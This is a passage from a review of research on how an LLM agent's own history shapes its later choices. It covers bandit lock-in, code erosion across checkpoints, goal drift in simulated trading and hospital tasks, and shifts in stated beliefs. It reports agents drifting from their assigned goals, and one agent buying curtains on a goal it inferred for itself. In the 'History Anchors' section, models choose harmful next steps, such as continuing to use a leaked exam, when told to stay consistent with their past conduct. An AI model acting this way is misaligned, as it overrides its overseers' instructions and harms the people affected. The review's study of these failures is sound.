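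Comparing the same phase in different positions is a better test. The paper's adjustment scores imply that GPT-4o ordered about 158 units in the low-margin phase when that phase came first, and about 179 when it followed the high-margin phase. In the high-margin phase, it ordered about 180 units when that phase came first, and about 172 when it followed the low-margin phase. Both differences are in the direction that carry-over from the earlier phase would produce, as are 13 of the 18 comparisons across three models and three patterns of demand. This suggests carry-over, but it could be chance, because each condition had only ten repetitions and orders follow random demand.

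It is also unclear how the earlier phase would affect the later one. The published prompt template includes only the model's previous order, the resulting demand and profit, and its total profit so far. If the prompt contained nothing else, the earlier phase could influence the model only through those numbers. To test whether the history itself matters, researchers could give two copies of the model the same previous round and total profit, but give only one of them a full record of the earlier phase.

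### Many updates in one record

In the studies described so far, the model usually wrote something before it had all the facts. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model reads a history of changing facts without having to answer along the way. In the simplest version, a record lists several changes to the value of one variable, and the model reports the current value.

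Small models often return an old value of a variable instead of the current one. In one experiment, 331 of 333 errors by Qwen2.5-7B named an earlier value of the right variable. The position of a message can be enough to cause this, even without an earlier wrong answer by the model. Guo and colleagues moved a remark about an old preference closer to the question and left the messages otherwise identical. Although the remark was clearly marked as out of date, Qwen2.5-7B gave the old preference 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never did so in either position.

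A simplified model of attention suggests how old values can win. Suppose the current value has attention score *s*, and *k* old values have scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ. The odds of copying the current value instead of an old one are then:

*e*ˢ / (*e*^*s*₁ + … + *e*^*s*ₖ)

If the current value's score is 2 higher than that of every old value, it has about 7.4 times the weight of any one of them. The model then copies the current value 88% of the time when there is one old value, but only about half the time when there are seven, even though the current value's score is the same.

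Stronger models did much better on practical decisions. Guo and colleagues wrote 24 scenarios in which an agent books services for a project or schedules sessions while the requirements change. In each scenario, at least two earlier decisions had once been the best choice but no longer were. The scheduling logs also included old plans based on outdated requirements. Given the full history, GPT-5 chose the best action on 92 of 96 prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 95, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 92 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 88. In the remaining cases, the answer was missing, cut off or badly formatted, so every readable decision was correct.

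Outdated information in the record therefore doesn't have to mislead a capable model. Models may do worse in the sharded conversations because of their own premature answers, but the tasks and models also differ. Guo and colleagues explicitly stated the rules for replacing old requirements, which ordinary users rarely do.

To control for length, they padded a summary of the current requirements with the repeated word "note" until it had as many words as the full history. On the longer booking tasks, Gemini chose the best action on all 24 prompts with the full history but on only 2 of 24 with the padded summary, mostly because it gave no usable answer. Repetitive filler can therefore hurt performance more than the history it replaces, and comparing the history only with the padded summary would have made the history look helpful.

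Strong models often failed another task in the same study. They read a log of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, then had to say which item a given slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40, though nine of Opus's responses reached the output limit before giving an answer. Both were right in all 40 cases when given a list of the final contents instead of the log.

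The models struggled to work out the present state from the log. Many of their wrong answers named an item that the slot had held earlier, but this is weak evidence that the models favor old information. After so many moves, almost every item has probably been in almost every slot, so nearly any slip in following the log would produce such an answer. To test for influence from the past, researchers could add the list of final contents to the end of the log. A model that still named an old item would be favoring the history over the stated contents.

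## Testing whether identical starts lead to different end states

An evaluator can also look for lock-in, where repeated runs settle on different options, by starting many runs from the same prompt and state of the world and comparing where they end. This does not require editing the record.

The average result can't reveal lock-in. If half the runs always choose A and the other half always choose B, the average share of A is 50%, just as it would be if every run alternated between them. The evaluator therefore has to plot the distribution of end states across runs. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. On average, the trained models did about as well as standard algorithms, but they were more likely than untrained models to stop exploring early and fail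 badly.

### Fifty choices between equal options

Suppose each run makes 50 choices between two equally good options, and the evaluator records the share of A.

If each of the 50 choices in a run is an independent fair coin toss, the share of A choices has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 0.07. The agent then chooses A between 18 and 32 times in about 97% of runs.

A Pólya urn shows what happens when each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. The urn starts with one A ball and one B ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same kind. If the first draw is A, the urn then holds two A balls and one B ball, so the next draw is A with probability 2/3.

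Any particular sequence with *k* draws of A and 50 − *k* of B has the same probability, whatever its order:

*k*! (50 − *k*)! / 51!

There are 50! / [*k*! (50 − *k*)!] such sequences, so the probability of drawing A exactly *k* times is 1/51 for every *k*. A run is as likely to end with no A draws as with 25 or 50. The share of A draws has a standard deviation of about 0.29.

| Process | Standard deviation of the share of A | Runs with at least 80% of one option |
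|---|---|---|
| Independent fair choices | 0.07 | about 1 in 40,000 |
| Urn | 0.29 | 43% |
| Every run repeats its first choice | 0.50 | 100% |

Longer runs make the difference clearer. After 5,000 choices, the standard deviation is 0.007 for coin tosses but still 0.29 for the urn. Each urn settles on a stable share, but that share differs from run to run.

### What two peaks add

A distribution with peaks near 0 and 1 means that early choices have more influence than in this urn. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) generalises the urn by making the chance of drawing a colour proportional to the number of its balls raised to a power α. With α = 2, the chance of drawing A from an urn with two A balls and one B ball is 4/5 instead of 2/3. One colour takes over when α is above 1, and the shares even out when it is below 1. *The three faces of entropy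 for complex systems* (2017) likewise places the ordinary urn at the boundary between nearly independent draws and "winner takes all".

An urn with α = 1 also produces two peaks if each draw adds two or more balls, so two peaks don't identify the exact rule. A wide spread can also occur when runs still switch. Suppose an agent repeats its previous choice with probability 0.95. Over 50 choices, the standard deviation is 0.28, almost the same as the urn's. But this agent switches about once every 20 choices, so over 500 choices the standard deviation falls to about 0.10. An evaluator who sees a wide spread should therefore extend the runs and check whether it narrows.

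### Choosing between two peers

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model pass arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers. In the main version, peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%, but the model didn't know these rates. Before each of 50 rounds, the prompt showed how often it had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right. Each model played 30 runs.

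For comparison, Choi and colleagues used Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), a standard exploration algorithm. In round *t*, it gives each peer a score and picks the higher one:

Score = success rate + √(log *t* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the algorithm has tried that peer, so the second term gives a larger bonus to peers tried less often. In round 20, a peer that got 9 of 15 questions right scores 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05. A peer that got 2 of 5 right scores 0.40 + 0.77 = 1.17, so UCB picks the second peer, despite its lower accuracy so far.

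The UCB runs formed a single peak, with most choices going to the better peer. The runs of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 mostly ended near 0 or 50 choices of peer A, so some runs stayed with the worse peer almost throughout. Each model's runs still split this way when both peers were right half the time, although GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others.

Choosing the worse peer is partly excusable because no method could reliably find the better one in 50 rounds. It would take about 200 questions to each peer for a gap of 10 percentage points to equal two standard errors. But this also means the models had far too little evidence to stop testing the other peer.

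In a version where the two peers had success rates of 60% and 40%, Qwen chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds in 50% of runs, the same share expected from picking a peer at random and keeping it. The share fell to 23.3% when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when an external calculator supplied the scores, matching UCB itself. Qwen could evidently follow exploration scores but couldn't reliably calculate them.

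Runs of this task soon contain different evidence, so different end states don't by themselves show path dependence. Peer A might get its first three questions right in one run and wrong in another, and a good agent should respond to that. The prompt also contained only totals, so the order of earlier choices couldn't influence the model. Its runs ended differently because of how it used those totals, including its failure to test a peer it had little data on.

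### A hundred trips to two planets

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 play a space explorer who chooses between Planet X and Planet Y on each of 100 trips. The prompt listed the destination and result of every earlier trip. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing first. Each condition had 200 runs.

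In the symmetric version, both planets had gold on 25% of trips. The table compares some of the results with the two reference processes, recalculated for 100 choices, and with people in an earlier experiment.

| Player | Average share of X | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent fair choices | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Urn | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| People | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1, temperature 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
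| DeepSeek, temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Gemini-2.5, temperature 0 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Gemini-2.5, temperature 2 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Hardly any of DeepSeek's runs were balanced, even though its average looks perfectly balanced. At temperature zero, in 97% of its runs, it chose the same planet on at least 80% of trips. The figures for Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4.1 were 95% and 90%, compared with 42% for the urn. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 9% of the time.

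The models almost always chose X on the first trip, which shows a preference for its name or its position in the prompt. A fixed preference would have kept nearly every run on X, but DeepSeek chose X only half the time overall, so many of its runs must have left X early and then stayed with Y. Something in the record therefore caused the split, though it could have been either the gold the model happened to find or its own earlier choices.

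Wang and colleagues favour an explanation based on rewards. They fitted a learning model in which each planet has a value *V*. After a visit with reward *r*, the value changes by a fraction *A* of the surprise:

*V* ← *V* + *A*(*r* − *V*)

The probability of choosing Y is then:

*P*(Y) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−τ[*V*(Y) − *V*(X)]))

A larger τ makes the player choose the higher-value planet more consistently. The fitted learning rates were low (0.09 to 0.22), while τ was almost exactly 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. They conclude that slow learning and nearly deterministic choice turn early luck into a lasting preference.

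That limit on τ seems too low to explain the behaviour. If *r* is 1 for gold and 0 for nothing, a planet that gives gold a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25. Against an unvisited planet with a value of 0, τ = 5 gives only a 78% chance of choosing it again, yet DeepSeek stayed after 97% of failures. Either the true τ is much higher, or the model tends to repeat its last letter whatever it found. The second possibility would be closer to self-anchoring, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding this tendency to future models. An evaluator could test for it with two records that show the same number of visits and the same amount of gold for each planet, but where the final run of visits is to one planet in the first record and to another in the second.

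In the asymmetric version, X had gold on 75% of trips and Y on 25%. At their best settings, the models earned about 73 or 74 rewards, compared with an expected 75 for an oracle that knows the better planet from the start. Wang and colleagues call this rigid exploitation that falls short of the oracle. But any real learner has to use some trips to find out which planet is better, and the study didn't test UCB or a similar algorithm. The better planet was also the one the models tended to pick first. Giving Y the higher rate would show whether the models can overcome that preference.

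In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) had already found the same pattern in an older model, Mixtral-8x7B. They had it choose repeatedly between two buttons whose rewards varied with a standard deviation of 10. When the averages were 99 and 101, the model would have needed about 200 presses of each button for the difference to reach two standard errors, but it typically committed to one after a few presses, often the one with the lower average. It also settled on one button when both averages were 100, although it wrote out a thought before each choice. Raising the temperature barely changed this, even up to the point where the model's replies became unusable.

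### Separating the record from a fixed preference

Evaluators can randomise the order of the options to offset a preference for one position, but doing so only once per run can create two peaks. A model that always picks the first option would choose A every time in about half of the runs and B every time in the rest, even if its earlier choices had no effect on later ones. Shuffling the options before every choice avoids this.

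The next table shows what each explanation predicts if the evaluator keeps the order fixed and swaps the labels in a second set of runs.

| Explanation | Choices without a record | Shares in full runs | After swapping the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference for a label or position | Nearly all the same | One peak near 0 or 1 | The peak moves to the other option |
| Lock-in through the record | Any mixture | Two peaks | Two peaks remain |
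| The agent learns which option is better | Any mixture | One peak near the better option | The peak stays with that option |

Qwen often sent nearly all questions to peer A, even when A was right only 10% of the time and peer B 50%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to an overreaction to early results, but early results would usually have favoured B. A simpler explanation is that Qwen preferred the peer at the top of the list. Or Qwen may have compared success rates without considering how often it had tried each peer. If the prompt showed an untried peer's success rate as 0%, a single success would have made A look better than an untried B.

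Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, compared choices with and without a record directly. They asked models the same multiple-choice question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in one conversation, shuffling the options each time. The B-score of an answer *a* is the difference between its two frequencies:

B-score(*a*) = *P*(*a* in separate conversations) − *P*(*a* in one conversation)

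When asked for a random choice, GPT-4o varied its answers more within one conversation than across separate ones, whereas lock-in from the record would make them more alike. The average share of its favourite answer fell from 77% in separate conversations to 29% in one conversation, close to an even split between four options. For questions about its opinion, the share fell less, from 89% to 68%.

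The preference for one answer therefore existed without a record of earlier choices, and seeing the record weakened it. Each choice made the same choice less likely next time, the reverse of an urn model. This is sensible, because a user who asks for a random digit 30 times probably wants different digits. In the earlier experiments, the models that copied a planted wrong answer had seen a record containing only that answer, which suggests repeating it.

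Like any average, a B-score averaged over many conversations can hide lock-in, so an evaluator should also plot the share in every conversation.

Shares are less useful when a run ends in a single decision, such as the shop's choice of database. Each run's share is then either 0 or 1, and an even split across runs could result from a random choice at the last step. To find out when the decision became fixed, the evaluator can save several runs after step five and continue ten copies of each. If all ten copies of one run end with documents and all ten copies of another end with tables, the first five steps settled the outcome. If the copies of each run split evenly, those steps had little effect. When the early steps did matter, editing the record in some copies while keeping the files the same would show whether the influence came from the record or the world.

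### When an agent inherits its own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems with a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the files it produced for the previous one, but not the earlier conversation. Its early choices can therefore influence later ones only through those files, including any comments or notes it left in them.

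In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool that at first handles only Python. Later specifications add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes the rules for Python directly into its search function will have to rewrite much of it later. The specifications describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the design. It never sees the tests.

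None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Across the models, the share of checkpoints where the code passed the tests of core features fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions, which they call erosion. They give each function a mass:

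Mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. A function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines, and erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a combined mass of 100, so erosion is 67%.

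Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and averaged 0.68. The share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5% of runs. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. In 473 Python projects with public histories, erosion rose in 53% of cases and averaged 0.34, but the comparison is rough because these projects had different requirements.

These results are consistent with poor early designs making later work harder, but they don't establish it. Later specifications may be harder whatever code the agent starts with, and programs naturally become more complex as they gain features. The main results also use only one run per model, so they can't show how much repeated runs from the same empty folder would diverge.

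The missing test is to have the same agent continue after the third checkpoint from its own program and, separately, from a better-structured one that passes the same tests. If it did worse at the fifth checkpoint when starting from its own program, the earlier design would be responsible. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately avoid replacing the agent's code with a reference solution, because that would break the chain from early decisions to later problems. But adding such a replacement as a second condition, alongside the original runs, would measure how much those decisions affect later work.

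One result counts slightly against the idea that messy code leads to more messy code. Prompts that asked for better code lowered erosion at the first checkpoint, but in most cases erosion then grew about as fast as it did without those prompts. If poor structure made later additions worse, a cleaner start should have slowed that growth. The cleaner code didn't pass more checkpoints either. The evidence is weak because the prompts could also have affected the agent's work at later checkpoints.

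### Different starts that converge

Runs can take different routes to the same result. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions ten times each by searching for information. The number of steps and the order of actions varied between runs, but the agent was right all ten times on 64 questions and wrong all ten times on 23. If every attempt had a 70% chance of success, only about three questions would be right all ten times. Success therefore depended far more on the question than on the route. Runs could also agree on a wrong answer. On 21 questions, the agent was nearly always wrong but gave the same answer in at least 60% of runs.

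Even different starting points can lead to the same end. Song, Cao and colleagues (*Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, 2025) gave models a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another word with the same total. Each answer became the next prompt. From 100 different starting words, including nonsense such as "ZZXX", Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached "ATTITUDE" within ten steps in 89 chains and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 99. The median chain took two steps to get there with Claude and one with Gemini.

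After reaching "ATTITUDE", Gemini alternated between that word and "DISCIPLINE". Only 15.7% of Claude's answers in these chains were valid, largely because after reaching "ATTITUDE" it usually repeated that word or gave one with the wrong total. GPT-5 nano didn't converge on a small set of words, and in a larger experiment it produced 645 different ones.

The starting point could stop affecting a chain because each prompt contained only the current word. Two chains that reached "ATTITUDE" by different routes then had the same prompt, and so the same probabilities for the next step. An agent that keeps its full record would still have a different prompt for each route. The experiment is good evidence that some models strongly favour certain words, but it doesn't show what an agent with a long record will do.

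The instruction also affects whether a loop converges. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) repeatedly fed a model's output back to it. The text's meaning settled into a stable region when the model was told to paraphrase the text, but kept changing when it was told to negate it.

Conversations with a longer history can settle too. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), two copies of the same model debated one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The researchers turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted the topic's average. Each model's conversations tended to move towards a region specific to that model, whatever the topic. Selected conversations returned to similar regions when repeated, and the models' regions remained distinct when neither copy had a side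 to defend.

Ko and Geiping also report a separation score above 1 for every model, but that number is not evidence of separate regions. The score divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies. For models A and B with spreads *W*_A and *W*_B and average positions μ_A and μ_B, it equals:

1 + *W*_B / *W*_A + |μ_A − μ_B|² / *W*_A

It is above 1 whenever B's replies vary at all, and equals 2 if the two models have the same average position and spread. The plotted paths and the repeated conversations are better evidence.

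Ko and Geiping also describe an earlier finding by Anthropic that in more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's tendencies. If so, earlier turns could strongly influence later ones even though nearly every conversation ends the same way. An urn with strong reinforcement also ends the same way in nearly every run if each run starts with many more A balls than B balls. An evaluator could test whether such a conversation depends on its early turns by replacing them with turns that lean the other way and checking whether it still reaches the usual end.

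## Testing whether past conduct overrides an agent's goals

In most of the tests so far, the agent had the same goal throughout, so its record could only affect how well it pursued that goal. But some jobs require an agent to change goals. The shop might ask its agent to spend a month cutting the website's hosting costs and then go back to making the site fast. The agent might instead keep cutting costs, because its record now contains a month of doing so.

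### Returning from a temporary goal

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether past conduct overrides an agent's goals, using a simulated hedge fund. At each step, which represents one quarter, the agent receives money and a list of stocks with growth forecasts. It can look up a company's carbon emissions and buy or sell stocks. The companies with high growth also have high emissions, so the agent can't pursue both profit and low emissions.

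In the main test, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) sets the goal of minimising emissions, but tells the agent to maximise profit first, until the fund reaches $5 billion. The researchers choose in advance how many steps this takes, from 2 to 64, and the agent's purchases don't affect it. The agent has to look up the fund's value to find out that it has reached $5 billion. The agent is scored on the ten steps after that point. In a harder version, news articles and emails during those ten steps contain complaints about the cost of environmental investing, but no orders to change the agent's goal.

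Goal drift is a departure from the assigned goal, and Arike and colleagues measure it in two ways:

- Drift through actions = φ_b − φ_e
- Drift through inaction = ψ_e − ψ_b

Here φ is the share of available money that the agent puts into low-emission stocks, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio in high-emission stocks. The subscript *e* marks the tested run, and *b* marks a baseline run that pursued low emissions from the start. If the baseline agent puts 80% of its money into low-emission stocks and the tested agent puts in 60%, drift through actions is 0.2. An agent that makes only correct purchases after the switch but keeps everything it bought before has no drift through actions and a lot of drift through inaction.

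Failing to sell a stock differs from buying the wrong one because it leaves an earlier decision in place instead of making a new one. The prompts in Arike, Donoway and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) tell the agent to sell its high-emission stocks and that the forecasts already account for trading fees, so the expense of selling is not a reason to keep old stocks.

For both scores, the researchers set negative differences to zero in each pair of runs before averaging, so chance alone produces some measured drift. If the true difference were zero and the measured differences varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would be about 0.04.

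Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, never drifted through actions in 240 runs, but its score for drift through inaction reached 0.72 after 64 steps of profit-seeking followed by hostile messages. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, even without such messages. Drift generally grew with the length of the profit phase and was larger through inaction than through actions. All the runs for a given model and phase length continued from the same first phase, so they don't show how much the result depends on that particular history.

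### The history and the portfolio

A longer profit phase leaves the agent with both a longer record of profit-seeking and a more complicated portfolio. To separate their effects, Arike and colleagues emptied the record at the switch but kept the portfolio and the system prompt. Drift no longer rose with the length of the first phase. This is the study's best evidence that the record caused the rise, although it comes from only ten runs per condition.

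To check whether length affected drift, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Most drift scores were much lower than with the real history, so length is unlikely to be the main cause.

Arike and colleagues then replaced the agent's messages and tool results with random strings, leaving the user's messages in place. Drift rose with the number of these exchanges, which they take as suggestive evidence that agents match the pattern of their earlier turns. This would resemble self-conditioning, except that the agent would be repeating its earlier conduct rather than its errors. But an agent that copies random strings can't call its tools, so it gets the highest possible drift score without pursuing any other goal. The test shows that models may continue a meaningless pattern, but not that they adopt a goal from their past conduct.

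### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with newer models and a simpler score, calculated at every step:

Drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in aligned stocks − money in misaligned stocks) / total money

If the agent has invested everything, the score is the misaligned share of its portfolio, so a portfolio that is 70% aligned and 30% misaligned scores 0.3. The score returns to zero if the agent corrects itself, but it doesn't distinguish buying the wrong stocks from failing to sell ones the agent already held.

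Every newer model showed almost no drift through 30 steps of pressure to invest in cleaner companies when its goal was profit and there was no earlier drift in its history. Menon and colleagues then had the models continue, for ten steps, a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted under that pressure. The table compares this with two other tests. In the goal reversal, a model pursues profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrite its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. In the last test, the researchers set profit as the goal in the system prompt but request low emissions in a user message.

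| Model | After taking over the drifted run | After the goal reversal | Followed the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | kept to the assigned goal | switched | in all runs |
| GPT-5-mini | kept to the assigned goal | switched | in all runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | usually identified the goal but pursued it imperfectly | switched | more often than without reasoning |
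| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | some drift | kept the old goal | rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | usually identified the goal but pursued it imperfectly | switched | rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | continued the drift | switched | rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | continued the drift | kept the old goal | third most often |

A model that resists pressure from a clean start may therefore still drift when it inherits a history of giving in. It is less clear how much of the inherited drift comes from the record, because the new model also inherits GPT-4o mini's portfolio and so starts with a high drift score whatever it has read. Menon and colleagues didn't repeat the test of emptying the record and keeping the portfolio. The best evidence that the record matters is that Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally increased the drift after taking over, whereas leaving the portfolio alone would have kept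 it level. However, all of these runs continued a single run by GPT-4o mini.

The portfolio seems to matter more in a second takeover test, where GPT-4o mini spent 32 steps on a temporary emissions goal and then ten more steps after it should have returned to profit. Of the newer models, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. Most others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old environmental stocks. In a related run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B called two holdings "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because nobody had explicitly ordered it to sell.

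The prompt caused some of this. Menon and colleagues added a sentence to tell the agent that its budget included earlier investments, which it could sell. GPT-5-mini, which had pursued the goal imperfectly, then pursued it consistently. The other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted marginally more.

The goal-reversal test comes closest to a test of self-anchoring, because each model reads its own history. Menon and colleagues expected models to be especially susceptible to their own messages, but they didn't give the same models an equivalent history from another agent. Contrary to their expectation, Gemini 2.5 Flash continued GPT-4o mini's drift but readily dropped its own earlier goal, though the two tests differ in other ways.

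The last column of the table gives scores for instruction hierarchy, the priority a model gives to the system prompt over later messages. These scores predict resistance to drift poorly. Qwen3-235B respected the system prompt more often than the Gemini models but drifted more. This is not very surprising, since deciding whom to obey when two people disagree is a different problem from noticing that past conduct conflicts with an instruction nobody has withdrawn. The study included too few models to estimate precisely how weak the relationship is.

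Menon and colleagues also built a hospital simulation in which the agent must put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, under pressure to put the sickest first. Drift is the number of wrongly ordered pairs in the queue divided by the largest possible number. Models recovered much better than in the trading simulation, and after taking over from a GPT-4o mini run under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. The researchers' main explanation is that sorting a queue is simpler than trading. It may also be that earlier mistakes disappear as patients leave the queue, whereas a stock stays in the portfolio until someone sells it. Drift means departing from instructions, which isn't always bad conduct, since an agent that drifts in the hospital simulation is putting sicker uninsured patients ahead of insured ones.

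### Acting without a task

If past conduct can compete with an agent's goal, it might also guide the agent when the goal is missing. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* tests this by taking situations from the middle of household, science and shopping tasks and replacing every copy of the task description with "xxxx". The researchers kept the earlier actions and the current surroundings, and told the model it could ask a question.

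GPT-5.6 Sol acted without asking about the task in 81.3% of its responses on household tasks, 36.7% on science tasks and 94.6% on shopping tasks. It did so most often when the next step was obvious, such as opening a safe after carrying a phone to it. In household situations of this kind, it acted without asking 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% when an object, destination or procedure was still undecided.

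Carrying on isn't necessarily a mistake, because the earlier actions came from an agent that knew the task. Someone who has picked up a phone and walked to a safe probably wants the phone in the safe. The study also kept the history in every condition, so it can't separate the influence of past actions from the influence of the surroundings.

In one shopping run, this kind of inference went wrong. The record showed that the agent had just selected grey curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user's goal was missing, inferred that grey must have been a requirement because there was otherwise no reason to click on it, and bought the curtains. It treated an earlier choice, presented as its own, as evidence of what the user wanted.

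A further experiment gave models a complete new task for which the next action from the original run was wrong. Seven open models took that action in at most 10% of responses before the researchers trained them on examples of similar tasks. Training raised the rate in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. For Ministral-8B on household tasks, it rose from 6.0% to 55.0%. After training, one Qwen3-8B model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

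According to the researchers, training on examples doesn't force a model to check the task, because it can often predict an example's next action from the surroundings alone. To counter this, they added a penalty for predictions that became less sensitive to a change of task. The penalty raised Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% with ordinary training to 47.6%, and the model repeated the old action less often.

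### Continuing a harmful course

Past conduct could also compete with what a model learned in training, including its reluctance to do harm. For *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) wrote 100 short scenarios in ten fields, including healthcare, finance and academic work. Each describes three harmful actions the agent has already taken and offers four next steps: stop and report the harm, pause for a review, continue, or do something worse. In one scenario, the agent has bought a leaked exam and studied from it, and a classmate asks whether it will keep using the exam.

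The study tested 17 models with a neutral prompt and with an added instruction that favoured consistency with past behaviour. It also tested the added instruction after histories with only safe actions. The table shows how often some of the models chose a harmful step.

| Model | Harmful history, neutral prompt | Harmful history, consistency instruction | Safe history, consistency instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
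| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% | at most 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | at most 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% | at most 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% | at most 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | at most 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 76% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% | at most 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% | 4% |

The first column of results, where nothing urged the models to be consistent, is the most relevant to path dependence. There, the strongest Claude and GPT models abandoned the harmful course every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually continued it, but the study has no condition with a neutral prompt and a safe history, so we don't know how often it would have chosen harm without the harmful history. The order of the options also mattered. Gemini's rate of harmful choices averaged 47% over three other orders.

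The jump to more than 90% mainly reflects obedience. When a model is told to be consistent, its history determines what the instruction means. A model that obeys will therefore choose the harmful option after a harmful history and the safe option after a safe one, which is what happened. The smaller models may have been less affected because they are worse at following such an instruction or at extending the pattern.

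It is still alarming that safety-trained models obey here. A useful comparison would give the models no history and directly order them to choose the harmful option. If the models refused that order but followed the consistency instruction, the history would be weakening a restraint that ordinary instructions can't overcome.

When models received the consistency instruction and only one of the three earlier actions was harmful, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose harm every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 44% of the time, while GPT-5.5 did so at most 3% of the time. When two of the three were harmful, GPT-5.5's rate rose to 76%.

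These percentages are rough because each model answered each scenario only once per condition. In this second experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 chose harm about 70% of the time after three harmful actions, compared with 91% in what appears to be the same condition in the main test. Rodríguez Salgado also turned off extended reasoning where possible. Since reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 switch in the goal reversal, turning it on might change these results too.

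### When other people's text changes the answer

A model's position can also change because of what others have written. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after a task. In some runs, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds, or one tried to persuade the other. In others, a model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched a political topic online.

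GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7% of the time after debates, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 24.9% of the time. Reading had less effect, with changes ranging from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4. The models' actions changed too. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-5 choose between actions that implied different positions, it chose differently after a debate 40.6% of the time.

The main comparison has no group that read or discussed something unrelated, so some of these changes may be noise. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers after reading, but the net movement was only 7.2 percentage points towards conservative positions after conservative texts and 1.4 points towards progressive positions after progressive ones. So some answers must have moved away from the position the text supported.

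Even a real change may not be path dependence, because a good argument is relevant information. Each model in the debates also read its opponent's case and wrote its own, so it is unclear whose arguments had the effect. Replacing the model's own speeches with neutral replies would show how much of the change came from the opponent.

For the reading task, Geng and colleagues tried to find out whether relevant arguments in the text caused the changes in answers. They hid up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. On a selection of conservative texts and questions, Grok 4 changed its answer 90% of the time after reading the full text and 83–90% of the time with those sentences hidden. The researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. But a long book has thousands of sentences, so many relevant ones probably remained. Grok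 4 also changed its answer 90% of the time when it read only the 200 selected sentences.

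## Reducing unwanted influence from past choices

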